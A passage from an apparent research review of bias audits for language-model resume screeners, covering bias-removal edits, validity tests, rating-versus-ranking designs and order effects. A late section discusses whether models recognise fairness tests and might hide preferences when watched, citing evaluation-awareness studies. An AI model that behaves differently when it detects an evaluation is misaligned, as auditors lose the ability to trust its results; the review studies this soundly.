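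Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but their raw figures don't fully support that. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White-named and 59% of Black-named candidates. If the edit had only closed the gap, the new rate should lie between those two, but the edited model accepted 67% of both groups. Mistral accepted 34% of White-named and 46% of Black-named candidates before the edit and about 33% of both afterwards, so its gap closed because it rejected more Black-named candidates. An employer would need to recheck how many applicants pass, and which ones, since MMLU doesn't measure how well a model judges resumes.

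Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They used a trained search to find 500 directions in Gemma 2B that together carried information about race, then replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average. This reduced the bias score for hiring by 38%. But they also learned directions from university applications written as prose, and when they used these on the same applications written as bulleted lists, the acceptance rate fell from 41% to about 4%. Karvonen and Marks' simpler direction was learned from short scenarios and still worked on full resumes, but no published study appears to have repeated the edit on other resumes or on newer models.

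Karvonen and Marks tested their method only on information technology resumes, and it may not work equally well for other occupations. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that removing race-linked features from a model reduced bias substantially in technical jobs but could increase it in manual ones. Reducing one bias can also worsen others, according to *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025). Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White and male with female candidates, so they couldn't have detected a new gap for groups such as Asian or older applicants.

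Editing activations also requires access to the model's internals. Employers who pay to use GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini don't have that access, so only the developers could make the edits.

### Removing race from embeddings

Embedding models don't have this obstacle because they return one vector per resume, which an employer could edit even if it came from a commercial service. *LEACE* (2023) provides a formula for editing embeddings so that no linear classifier, meaning one that separates groups with a flat boundary, can detect a chosen concept. The formula makes the smallest change that achieves this. Its tests included reducing gender bias in embeddings from BERT, an older language model. Apparently no one has published a test that removes race from resume embeddings and then reranks the resumes.

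The results for gender suggest that some information would remain. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applied the LEACE formula to a set of older word vectors and could still recover gender with 96.3% accuracy. More thorough removal can also remove useful information. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reduced the accuracy of recovering gender from 78.1% to 63.3%, but it also reduced the accuracy of recovering a person's profession by 6.7 points, which would be a serious loss in software that matches people to jobs.

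Leftover information may not affect a ranking. The LEACE formula gives both groups the same average vector, which should bring their average match scores close together for any job description. But a shortlist includes only the highest scorers, so a group whose scores vary more could still fill more of the places. The edit also wouldn't fix the instability that Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant found, since swapping names within a racial group removed about as many candidates as swapping between groups. Deleting the name before computing the embedding would fix the instability, but it would leave colleges and memberships on the resume.

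## Testing whether a screener can recognise the better candidate

A screener can score well on measures of racial bias without being able to recognise the better candidate. If an employer tossed a coin for each applicant, about half of the White-named applicants and half of the Black-named ones would get through, so the callback gap would be close to zero and the impact ratio close to 1. A model that gives every resume the same score would do even better in a name-swap audit, because changing the name would never change the score.

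A company can also select two groups at equal rates while screening only one of them carefully. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) describes a company that selects 35% of its male applicants rigorously and 35% of its female applicants indiscriminately, so a strong female applicant has no better chance than a weak one. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls this the "laziness" of equal selection rates and adds that the women hired this way will tend to perform worse, which creates a bad track record for women in general.

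To test whether a screener works, an auditor needs to know which candidate it should have chosen. One option is to compare the model with human raters, as *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues) did for GPT-4 on 736 resumes. But human raters make mistakes and have biases, so a model that agrees with them may only be repeating their errors and biases.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

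Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided human ratings by creating resumes so that they knew in advance which candidate was better qualified. They took 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology and sales jobs, from the hiring-software company Greenhouse. A language model split each description into required and preferred qualifications, then wrote a base resume with all of the required ones and none of the preferred ones. Removing one to three required qualifications produced a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred qualifications produced a stronger one.

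The stronger candidate in each pair has every listed qualification that the weaker one has, and at least one more, so nobody has to decide how much each qualification is worth. A candidate who knows Python and SQL is better than one who knows only Python, if SQL has any value for the job. If the second candidate knew Python and Java, which one is better would depend on the job.

For the equal pairs, the software reworded the base resume without changing its qualifications. Castleman and colleagues then gave the two versions different demographic signals, through either names or awards and memberships. They built 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones. The models could choose either candidate or abstain, and their instructions were to abstain if the two were equally qualified.

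Castleman and colleagues use two main measures:

criterion validity = (unequal pairs in which the model chooses the better candidate) ÷ (all unequal pairs)

discriminant validity = (equal pairs in which the model declines to choose) ÷ (all equal pairs)

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of unequally qualified candidates. It chooses the better candidate in 90 pairs, declines to choose in 8 and chooses the weaker candidate in 2, so its criterion validity is 0.90. It then compares 100 pairs of equally qualified candidates, each with one Black and one White candidate. It declines to choose in 70 pairs, chooses the Black candidate in 18 and chooses the White candidate in 12, so its discriminant validity is 0.70.

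A model over-assesses a candidate when it rates them too highly relative to the other one. In the equal pairs, the over-assessment rate is 0.18 for Black candidates and 0.12 for White candidates. In unequal pairs, Castleman and colleagues count the weaker candidate as over-assessed whenever the model doesn't choose the better one, including when it declines to choose.

Many employers need a ranking and wouldn't let the model decline to choose. If the same model had to choose in all 100 pairs of equally qualified candidates and picked the Black candidate 56 times, the forced-choice selection rates would be 0.56 for the Black candidates and 0.44 for the others. A rate of 0.5 means no preference.

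Neither validity measure is enough alone. A coin toss has a criterion validity of about 0.5 and a discriminant validity of 0, because it never declines to choose. A model that always declines has a criterion validity of 0 and a discriminant validity of 1.

### How nine models did

The table gives results for nine models from 2024 and 2025. The fourth column of percentages shows the share of unequal pairs in which the model chose the weaker candidate, calculated from the paper's breakdown of errors.

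| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Three apart | Average | Weaker candidate chosen | Declined on equal pairs, software engineers | Declined on equal pairs, nurse practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 96% | under 1% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 94% | under 1% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 93% | under 1% | 99% | 98% |
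| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 90% | 1% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 97% | 90% | 2% | 75% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 84% | 1% | 90% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 76% | 2% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 73% | 18% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 67% | 2% | 96% | 99% |

The larger and newer models generally did better. Castleman and colleagues conclude that many models can't consistently select the more qualified candidate, but in most of the failures the model refused to choose. Only Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate with any frequency.

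Criterion validity alone ranks the two Llama models misleadingly. Llama 3.3 70B comes last, and it does slightly worse than chance when candidates are one qualification apart. But it chose the weaker candidate in about 2% of pairs, compared with 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. An employer who has a recruiter review the undecided pairs would be much better off with the 70B model, though the recruiter would have many pairs to read.

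Castleman and colleagues also tried two rewordings of the prompt and found similar results overall, but the results for some models changed a great deal. With one rewording, written by a person, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software engineers fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89. The model declined to choose a candidate far more often, although the task was the same.

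### Preferences between equally qualified candidates

When only names signalled race and gender, over-assessment rates in equal pairs were almost the same, at 10% for White men, 11% for White women and Black men, and 12% for Black women. When awards and memberships signalled race and gender, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other groups.

The awards may explain part of that difference. A Black man's resume might mention an award from the "National Association of Black Professionals", which sounds like an ordinary professional body. The White man's equivalent was from the "European Men's Professional Association", and a model could pass over him because that award looks odd.

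The published over-assessment rates for unequal pairs are 39% to 46%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall results, in which the models failed to choose the better candidate in only about 15% of unequal pairs.

When the models had to choose, they selected White men least often overall. Some models favoured Black candidates and women for software engineering jobs. GPT-5 showed almost no preference, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed one even though it was the best at recognising the better candidate. Castleman and colleagues suggest that post-training overcorrected for earlier bias, but they did not test this. Gao and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own results.

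The preferences were weaker or reversed for a business development job that required German. Castleman and colleagues think the language requirement may have had some effect. The names they used make this more likely, because their examples of White-associated names include Bradley Schmitt, Emily Koch and Allison Schroeder. A model could reasonably guess that someone called Schroeder is more likely to speak German. The same surnames appear on resumes for other jobs, so the comparison is partly between Black Americans and Americans of German descent.

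Occupation also mattered when the models could decline to choose. The next table shows how often six of them chose each applicant when a Black and a White applicant were equally qualified.

| Model | Nurse practitioner: Black | White | Declined | Wind turbine technician: Black | White | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 14% | 49% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 21% | 38% | 39% | 43% | 19% |
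| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 13% | 54% | 30% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 33% | 28% | 36% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 8% | 84% | 18% | 21% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 1% | 98% | 8% | 4% | 88% |

GPT-4o-mini chose Black nurses twice as often as White ones but slightly preferred White technicians. Each occupation had only ten job descriptions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

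Castleman and colleagues also write that White software engineers did better than Black ones when models could decline. The race figures behind this claim are identical to the gender figures for all nine models, so one set was probably copied over the other. The claim shouldn't count as evidence until they correct the table.

### How reliable is the answer key?

Some of the responses counted as errors look like reasonable judgments. In one published example, seven of eight models declined to choose between a candidate with a computer science degree from Harvard and one who listed no education. The job description asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the candidate without a degree may have met the requirement. In another example, the stronger candidate differed by claiming "technical curiosity" and a passion for keeping up with industry trends. Six of nine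 models declined to choose, as many recruiters would.

The better resume also doesn't always keep all the weaker one's qualifications, though the definition requires it to. One product manager's resume gained a computer science degree and experience with AI tools, but lost a business degree and a line about managing suppliers' budgets. The new version is strictly better by the job description's list, but an employer who cared about budgets might disagree.

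Castleman and colleagues checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. If about 5% of the unchecked pairs were also flawed, Claude Sonnet 4's score of 96% could be close to the highest possible on the test.

Language models wrote nearly all of the resumes, which probably makes the task easier. When Castleman and colleagues started from real resumes that people had posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of 0.09, mostly because the models declined to choose more often. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.43. Even these resumes were edited to make one candidate clearly better. Real applicants usually have different strengths, which an employer has to weigh against each other.

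A Stanford student project by Sood gives some idea of how much harder that is. It used 1,594 real pairings of a resume with a startup job, all involving candidates who had already passed a recruiter's first screening. The best method had a 0.685 probability of ranking a randomly chosen candidate who advanced to an interview above one who did not, where chance would give 0.5. The recruiters may not have chosen the best candidates, so some of the method's apparent errors could be the recruiters' mistakes.

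### Resumes without names

Webster tested 13 models from eight AI services that anyone could use for free in 2025, measuring both bias and competence. The audit used three invented resumes: a well-qualified finance director, a reasonably qualified human resources manager and an underqualified applicant for a senior job in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters ranked them in that order. Each model scored the resumes from 1 to 100 under names associated with Black, Hispanic and White men and women, and with "Name Redacted" in place of a name.

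The nameless control can show whether a model raises scores for White names, lowers them for Black names or does both, which a comparison of the two groups alone can't show. It can also show whether the model reacts to the presence of any name, as Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have done with the fraud resume. The resume's average score was 62.5 without a name and lower for every named group.

| Change from the nameless score | Women | Men |
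|---|---|---|
| Black-associated names | −20.8 | −18.8 |
| Hispanic-associated names | −23.8 | −17.1 |
| White-associated names | −8.3 | −21.4 |

An ordinary audit would report that White names scored about 5 points higher than Black ones. That gap comes entirely from White women, since White men scored lower than Black men. Other models, by contrast, gave higher scores to resumes with names. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the finance resume 3 to 6 points higher with a name, for every group. Across the 13 models, no racial group consistently scored highest.

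Each nameless average comes from only six ratings, so it could be off by several points, though not by enough to explain a drop of 20. A bigger problem is that the text "Name Redacted" can itself affect the score. If it raised Gemini's scores, for example by suggesting a formal, anonymised hiring process, every named version would appear to be penalised.

Webster then tested the models' competence by having them score each nameless resume for the other two jobs as well. For the human resources job, GPT-4o gave the human resources resume 83, the fraud resume 61 and the finance resume 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89.

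Grok 3 had also given the finance and human resources resumes the same average score whichever group's names they carried, and when they carried no name. A standard audit of those two jobs would have found no bias. Webster uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for cases like this, where the model appears unbiased because it barely distinguishes between candidates.

In a further test, the models scored two versions of a restaurant worker's resume for the finance director job. One was plain, and the other was full of irrelevant financial terms, some of them in accounts of overhearing diners discuss working capital. GPT-4o gave both versions 10. Grok 3 gave the plain one 15 and the other 92. So Grok 3 could reject an obviously unsuitable applicant, and its failure was less complete than it appeared in the first test. But it seems to have relied on vocabulary, and all three original resumes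 were full of office vocabulary.

The study used only three resumes and three or four first names per group (the paper's text and appendix give different numbers). It is more useful as evidence that auditors should test models' competence than as a guide to which model to buy, particularly as newer models have replaced most of those tested.

### Caste-associated surnames and the form of the question

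*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) adapted Castleman and colleagues' method to the Indian labour market. It covered 14 jobs in technology, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a resume with all the required qualifications, then versions with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three preferred ones added. Four openly available models each judged the resulting 210 resumes 20 times.

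Experts in these fields checked the order of some of the pairs. Each pair differed by only one qualification, and the changed text was highlighted, yet the experts agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgments. A model that declines to choose in some of Castleman and colleagues' closest pairs may therefore not be doing badly.

Roy and colleagues asked the models for six kinds of judgment: a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two resumes, and a ranking of four. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model's average judgment fell after three required qualifications were removed from the resume.

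| Model | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |

MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 without the three qualifications, but it still answered yes every time. Changing the name would be unlikely to change that answer either. The comparison somewhat favours the 0–100 score, because it counts a drop of any size and a finer scale can register smaller drops.

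When comparing two resumes side by side, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order, which stops the order effect from favouring one group. In a preregistered test of five other models, order effects and ties between identical resumes mattered about as much as the demographic signals.

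For the caste test, Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have special protection under India's constitution, with other surnames. They made 80 named versions of each resume and had the models score them from 0 to 100. The type of surname had no significant overall effect on the scores.

Scores for the same resume sometimes differed sharply between names. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened software resume 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The paper classes only Nadar as a protected-group surname. Nemotron-3-Ultra favoured the protected-group surname on a legal resume, giving it 78 under Sneha Yadav and 55 under Sneha Jha. Roy and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and some large differences will occur by chance among thousands of scores.

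Caste, a hereditary social division within South Asian societies, is distinct from race, so a model could ignore caste-associated surnames while responding strongly to Black- and White-associated first names. Roy and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. They found 29 significant differences between groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender, all of them in Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores. In the one example they give, an orthopaedic surgeon's resume had a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. They don't report how many of the 29 involved Black and White names, or which group did better.

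## A preregistered test of five 2026 models: when the audit's design decides the result

The first audits of chat models disagreed about which group the models preferred, perhaps partly because some had the models score applicants one at a time and others had them rank a group. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had the same fourteen models judge requests for charitable aid both ways. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting data and sent 40,726 requests to five models. They did not find the reversal, though they could rule it out only in part.

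### Requests for aid, rated and ranked

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and added names that signal four racial groups and two genders. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in a set. The table compares each minority group with White claimants. A negative number in the last column means a lower place in the ranking.

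| Group | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | no detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (could be chance) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

These effects are tiny. Swapping an Asian claimant with the White claimant just below in one ranking out of 30 would produce a gap of 0.067 positions. Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a penalty. Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings but did not fall behind White claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran still chose Black job applicants for their main test, so they were looking for a reversal that Lukk had not found for that group.

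Lukk also compared transparent sets, which contain the same appeal under different names, with disguised sets, in which the appeals differ too. When dividing the money, the typical model gave every claimant the same amount in all the transparent sets that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent sets and $121 in the disguised ones. Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities models produce.

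Some of that rise would happen without any racial preference. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps and ignored their direction, so random variation can only raise the figure. Equal splits have no such variation. But suppose the difference between the White and Black claimants' amounts had a standard deviation of $1,000 across sets, for reasons unrelated to race. Over Lukk's 120 disguised sets, a race-blind model would then show a gap of about $73 on average.

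### How a disguised ranking works

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 invented profiles per domain from *AgentFairBench*: resumes for hiring, credit files for lending and emergency cases for triage. They gave each profile the 40 full names that Lukk had used, which made 480 versions per domain. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Each model rated every version from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no on whether to shortlist the applicant, approve the credit or escalate the case. It also ranked sets of four, with ties allowed.

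In the disguised sets, the four candidates differ in quality as well as race, so a single ranking cannot show racial preference. A White candidate may come first only because they have the best resume. The researchers therefore used a Graeco-Latin square, a grid that balances two properties at once. The example below uses the pattern Lukk published, with quality levels (1 is the best) in place of aid scenarios. Each row is one prompt.

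| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, quality 1 | Black, quality 2 | Hispanic, quality 3 | Asian, quality 4 |
| B | Black, quality 3 | White, quality 4 | Asian, quality 1 | Hispanic, quality 2 |
| C | Hispanic, quality 4 | Asian, quality 3 | White, quality 2 | Black, quality 1 |
| D | Asian, quality 2 | Hispanic, quality 1 | Black, quality 4 | White, quality 3 |

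Each race appears once at every quality level and once in every position. A model that ranks purely by quality gives each race an average rank of 2.5. If a model instead ranked every Black candidate one place lower, except the one already last, the Black candidates' ranks would become 3, 4, 2 and 4, an average of 3.25. The White candidates' average would improve to 2. Favouring whoever is listed first would help each race once, so the effect would cancel out.

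Vohra and Ravikiran gave each model 150 disguised sets per domain. They also made 150 placebo sets, in which quality varied in the same way but all four names came from the same race and gender. The placebo sets show how large a "racial" gap the method would produce when there is none.

This design could miss racial bias because it deliberately compares candidates of different quality, and names probably matter most when two candidates are nearly equal. A model could use race to choose between nearly equal candidates and still rank almost every disguised set by quality. Castleman and colleagues come closer to testing for this with equal pairs, which describe the same qualifications in different words.

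### Ratings, decisions and rankings

In the main test, the difference in hiring between Black and White applicants changed by 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking (95% interval −0.15 to +0.17). The interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, so this test alone provides little evidence about whether the choice between rating and ranking matters.

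They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's). About two of the 36 would look significant by luck alone. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a rising threshold:

threshold for the k-th smallest p-value = k × 0.05 ÷ 36

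If a p-value falls below its threshold, that result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. None of the 36 did.

The ratings came closest to a statistically significant difference. In hiring, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones on the five-point scale (interval +0.002 to +0.092), equivalent to one extra point on about one resume in 21. In lending, they scored 0.045 points higher (interval +0.016 to +0.074). The lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, but the smallest of the 36 p-values has to be below 0.0014 to count as significant. In triage, there was practically no difference.

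A small advantage for Black names in ratings is therefore quite likely real, at least for some of these models. Four of the five models showed it for hiring, and it is in the same direction as Lukk's result and about half the size. Vohra and Ravikiran mention this reading but report the effect as below their threshold. When they switched on reasoning for two models, those models' advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The two intervals overlap, so the drop could be due to chance.

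On the yes-or-no question, the callback gap in hiring was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2, and the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall. Vohra and Ravikiran don't say which group's rate they subtracted, but the gap is negligible in either direction. The five models together made 600 hiring decisions about Black-named applicants and 600 about White-named ones, so each decision is worth 0.17 points and the gap amounts to about one extra yes for one group.

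An interval that narrow suggests that names hardly ever changed an answer. But all 1,200 decisions concern the same 12 resumes. If none of them is near a model's border between yes and no, changing the name is unlikely to change the answer, and 12 other resumes could show a larger gap. The 14-model audit by Gao and colleagues, which used thousands of job postings, is better suited to finding borderline cases.

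### Equivalence bounds and planted disparities

In the first 150 disguised hiring sets, Black-named applicants differed from White-named ones by 0.03 positions, which was not statistically significant. But the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to +0.20, so the test could have missed even a penalty twice as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants.

An equivalence test asks whether the data can exclude an effect of a given size. The researchers choose that size, called the margin, and check whether the whole 90% interval lies within it:

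90% interval = estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

The equivalence bound is the end of the interval farther from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings from Lukk. After seeing the wide interval from their first sample, they ran 600 more disguised hiring sets.

| Black and White applicants in hiring | Estimate | 90% interval | Margin | Within the margin? |
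|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 | +0.010 to +0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, first 150 sets | +0.03 | −0.12 to +0.17 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, all 750 sets | +0.008 | −0.036 to +0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |

Passing the test means something different in the two formats. The full ranking sample gives an interval around zero, so any average difference between Black and White applicants is very small. The rating interval lies entirely above zero, so passing means only that the advantage for Black names is smaller than Lukk's 0.090, not that there is no advantage.

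Vohra and Ravikiran overstate their hiring result when they say the 0.052 bound excludes a ranking penalty of the published size. Lukk found that penalty for Asian claimants, whereas the 750-set estimate compares Black and White applicants. Every disguised set included an Asian applicant, so they could use the same data to test for a penalty against Asian names, but the estimates they give for Asian applicants are much less precise. They did not run extra sets in lending and triage, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a penalty of 0.067 positions there.

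Adding data after seeing an inconclusive result can also make a positive finding more likely. The researchers disclosed the extension and kept it out of their 36 planned comparisons, and the final interval is well inside the margin, so this is a minor concern.

As a second check, they planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them.

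| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detects planted disparities of 0.25 and above. At 0.05 and 0.10, the range that includes Lukk's ranking effect, the estimates are about right but their intervals include zero. It isn't clear whether the units are rank positions or standard deviations, but with four ranks the two are nearly the same. Planting a disparity checks the statistics but can't show whether the prompts would bring out a preference that a model has.

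They also gave Lukk's original aid appeals to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions behind White ones, almost exactly Lukk's figure, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher. Both effects are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero, so the rerun doesn't confirm them or settle whether aid and hiring really differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that if they do, forced ranking could be part of the reason. Lukk's instructions treated ties as invalid, while theirs allowed them. But by their own recalculation, the Asian penalty in Lukk's study was larger in the disguised sets (0.075 positions) than in the transparent ones (0.050), even though models almost never tried to tie disguised appeals. Another possible reason is that Lukk meant the disguised appeals to be equally strong, so a name could decide their order more easily than it could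 decide the order of strong and weak resumes.

### Being listed first

In the disguised sets, the first-listed candidate ranked 0.11 positions higher than quality and race would predict, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. The order effect was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The order effect looks about twice as large, but the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. The evidence supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that effects of the audit's design "rival" demographic bias, but it doesn't show that they exceed it.

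Order effects are much larger when a model must choose between two similar candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured that position. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between people for outcomes such as promotions and mortgages, and they picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. The effect can also run the other way, since the models that Roy and colleagues tested were better at choosing the stronger resume when it came second.

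A model's tendency to pick the first candidate listed produces a racial disparity when order and race are linked. Suppose an auditor always lists the White-named candidate first, and the model picks the first candidate 72% of the time. The impact ratio is then 28 ÷ 72, or 0.39, even if the model has no racial preference.

*Beyond the Name* (2026) reports a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 when models had to choose between a resume with minority markers and one without, and attributes the disparity to the forced choice. The models overwhelmingly picked the resume presented first, and they also preferred resumes with neutral content to those with any ethnic or cultural marker. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs and the disparity disappeared. The format therefore strongly affects the result, but ties can also hide a real preference.

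Rozado's first study shows that forcing models to choose between two candidates can make a preference much easier to see. The models saw each pair twice, with the names swapped, and chose the candidate with a woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's names had an advantage of only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference.

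In the forced choices in Rozado's second study, White candidates did worse by an extremely small margin when the documents stated each person's ethnicity. The difference disappeared when only names signalled ethnicity. Rozado drew those names from the most common ones in each group, many of which may be weak signals of race.

### Why identical candidates always tied

Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied the four candidates in every transparent set. Because each of those sets contains one profile under four names, the models may have noticed the test and hidden their preferences. Lukk considers a similar explanation for the equal splits of money. Lukk's evidence that these splits are specific to race and gender is that models rarely split the money equally between appeals that differed only in the cause of the person's need.

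But unlike a name, the cause of someone's need is a reason to treat claims differently. As a better control, Vohra and Ravikiran made sets with one profile under four names from the same race and gender, and varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied the candidates in all of those sets too, but in none of the disguised or placebo sets. The simplest explanation for the ties is that the four candidates had the same qualifications and the instructions allowed equal ranks. A model that masked a racial preference would also tie them, so the ties can't show whether a preference exists.

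A model's probabilities can sometimes show a bias even when its answers are tied. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 12 models, including the decision models JEV and Laya, on standard questions about social stereotypes. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, JEV chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the probabilities it gave to the other answers still leaned towards the stereotype. Vohra and Ravikiran recorded only the ranks, so they couldn't check for this.

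### Whether the models recognised a test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, one of the requests it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version the model chose from five options, including a test of fairness or demographic bias, and in the other it answered in its own words. The table shows how often the models called the request a fairness or bias test.

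| Request | Chose it from five options | Said so in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| One profile under four names, one per race | 100% | 89% |
| One profile, only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised set, races differ | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo set, races don't differ | 74% | 5% |
| Single profile | 50% | 0% |

The wording of the multiple-choice question seems to lead models to the fairness option. They chose it for 74% of the placebo sets, which contain no racial contrast to recognise. For single profiles, the rate averaged 50% but ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open question avoids this problem but probably undercounts recognition, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore treat the multiple-choice result as an upper limit on recognition and the open result as a lower limit. They scored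 the open answers by searching for keywords and did not validate that method.

Other research also finds that the wording of the question matters. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts as coming from evaluations or from real use. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 89% of the time. The lowest score was 76%, and chance is 50%. But questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another.

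Whether a model recognises a test matters only if recognition changes its answers. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that the patterns of gendered answers changed when prompts looked more like a test of gender bias. Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't test this link for race. In their transparent sets, the candidates were always identical, and the models nearly always recognised a test and always tied the candidates, so they couldn't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of identical content.

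Transparent side-by-side audits are therefore poor tests of racial preference, because the models tie when the auditor allows it, and the listing order can determine much of the result when the auditor forbids ties. Auditors can design a better test by varying the candidates' content, as in the disguised sets, and rotating the order.

This criticism does not apply to most published resume audits, which give a model one candidate at a time and never the same resume under another name. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that models "see the standard one coming", but in their own data, no model identified a single-profile request as a fairness test unprompted.

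### Few profiles, thin cues and short prompts

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that 12 profiles per domain and five names for each combination of race and gender are few. Dropping any one name or profile moved the main results by no more than 0.02, so no single one accounts for them, but the set as a whole could still be unusual. They also warn that names are a weak signal of race. Unlike Gaebler and colleagues, they didn't check whether the models associated the names with the intended groups.

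The name list makes that omission more serious. Lukk chose pairs that people rated as about equally competent and hardworking, so that a gap would more likely reflect race than perceived ability. But if a model penalises some Black-associated names because it associates them with lower competence, this selection leaves out the names most likely to show that penalty. Some names are also weak signals of race, such as Lee Williams for a White man.

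One of their side experiments shows how easily a design can create a false result. The researchers reworded the rating instructions for a subset of the hiring profiles, and Black-named applicants then appeared to score about 0.4 points lower than White-named ones. But the schedule that assigned names to resumes had given the Black names weaker resumes, which had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When the researchers compared the groups on the same resumes, the effect of the new wording was practically zero.

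The prompts were also very short. They called each profile "an application under review" and asked for a number, without describing an employer or listing a job's requirements. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't test company descriptions or an instruction to accept only a small share of applicants. Company descriptions widened the racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks' audit. The callback gap could therefore be near zero under these short prompts and much larger in an employer's own software.
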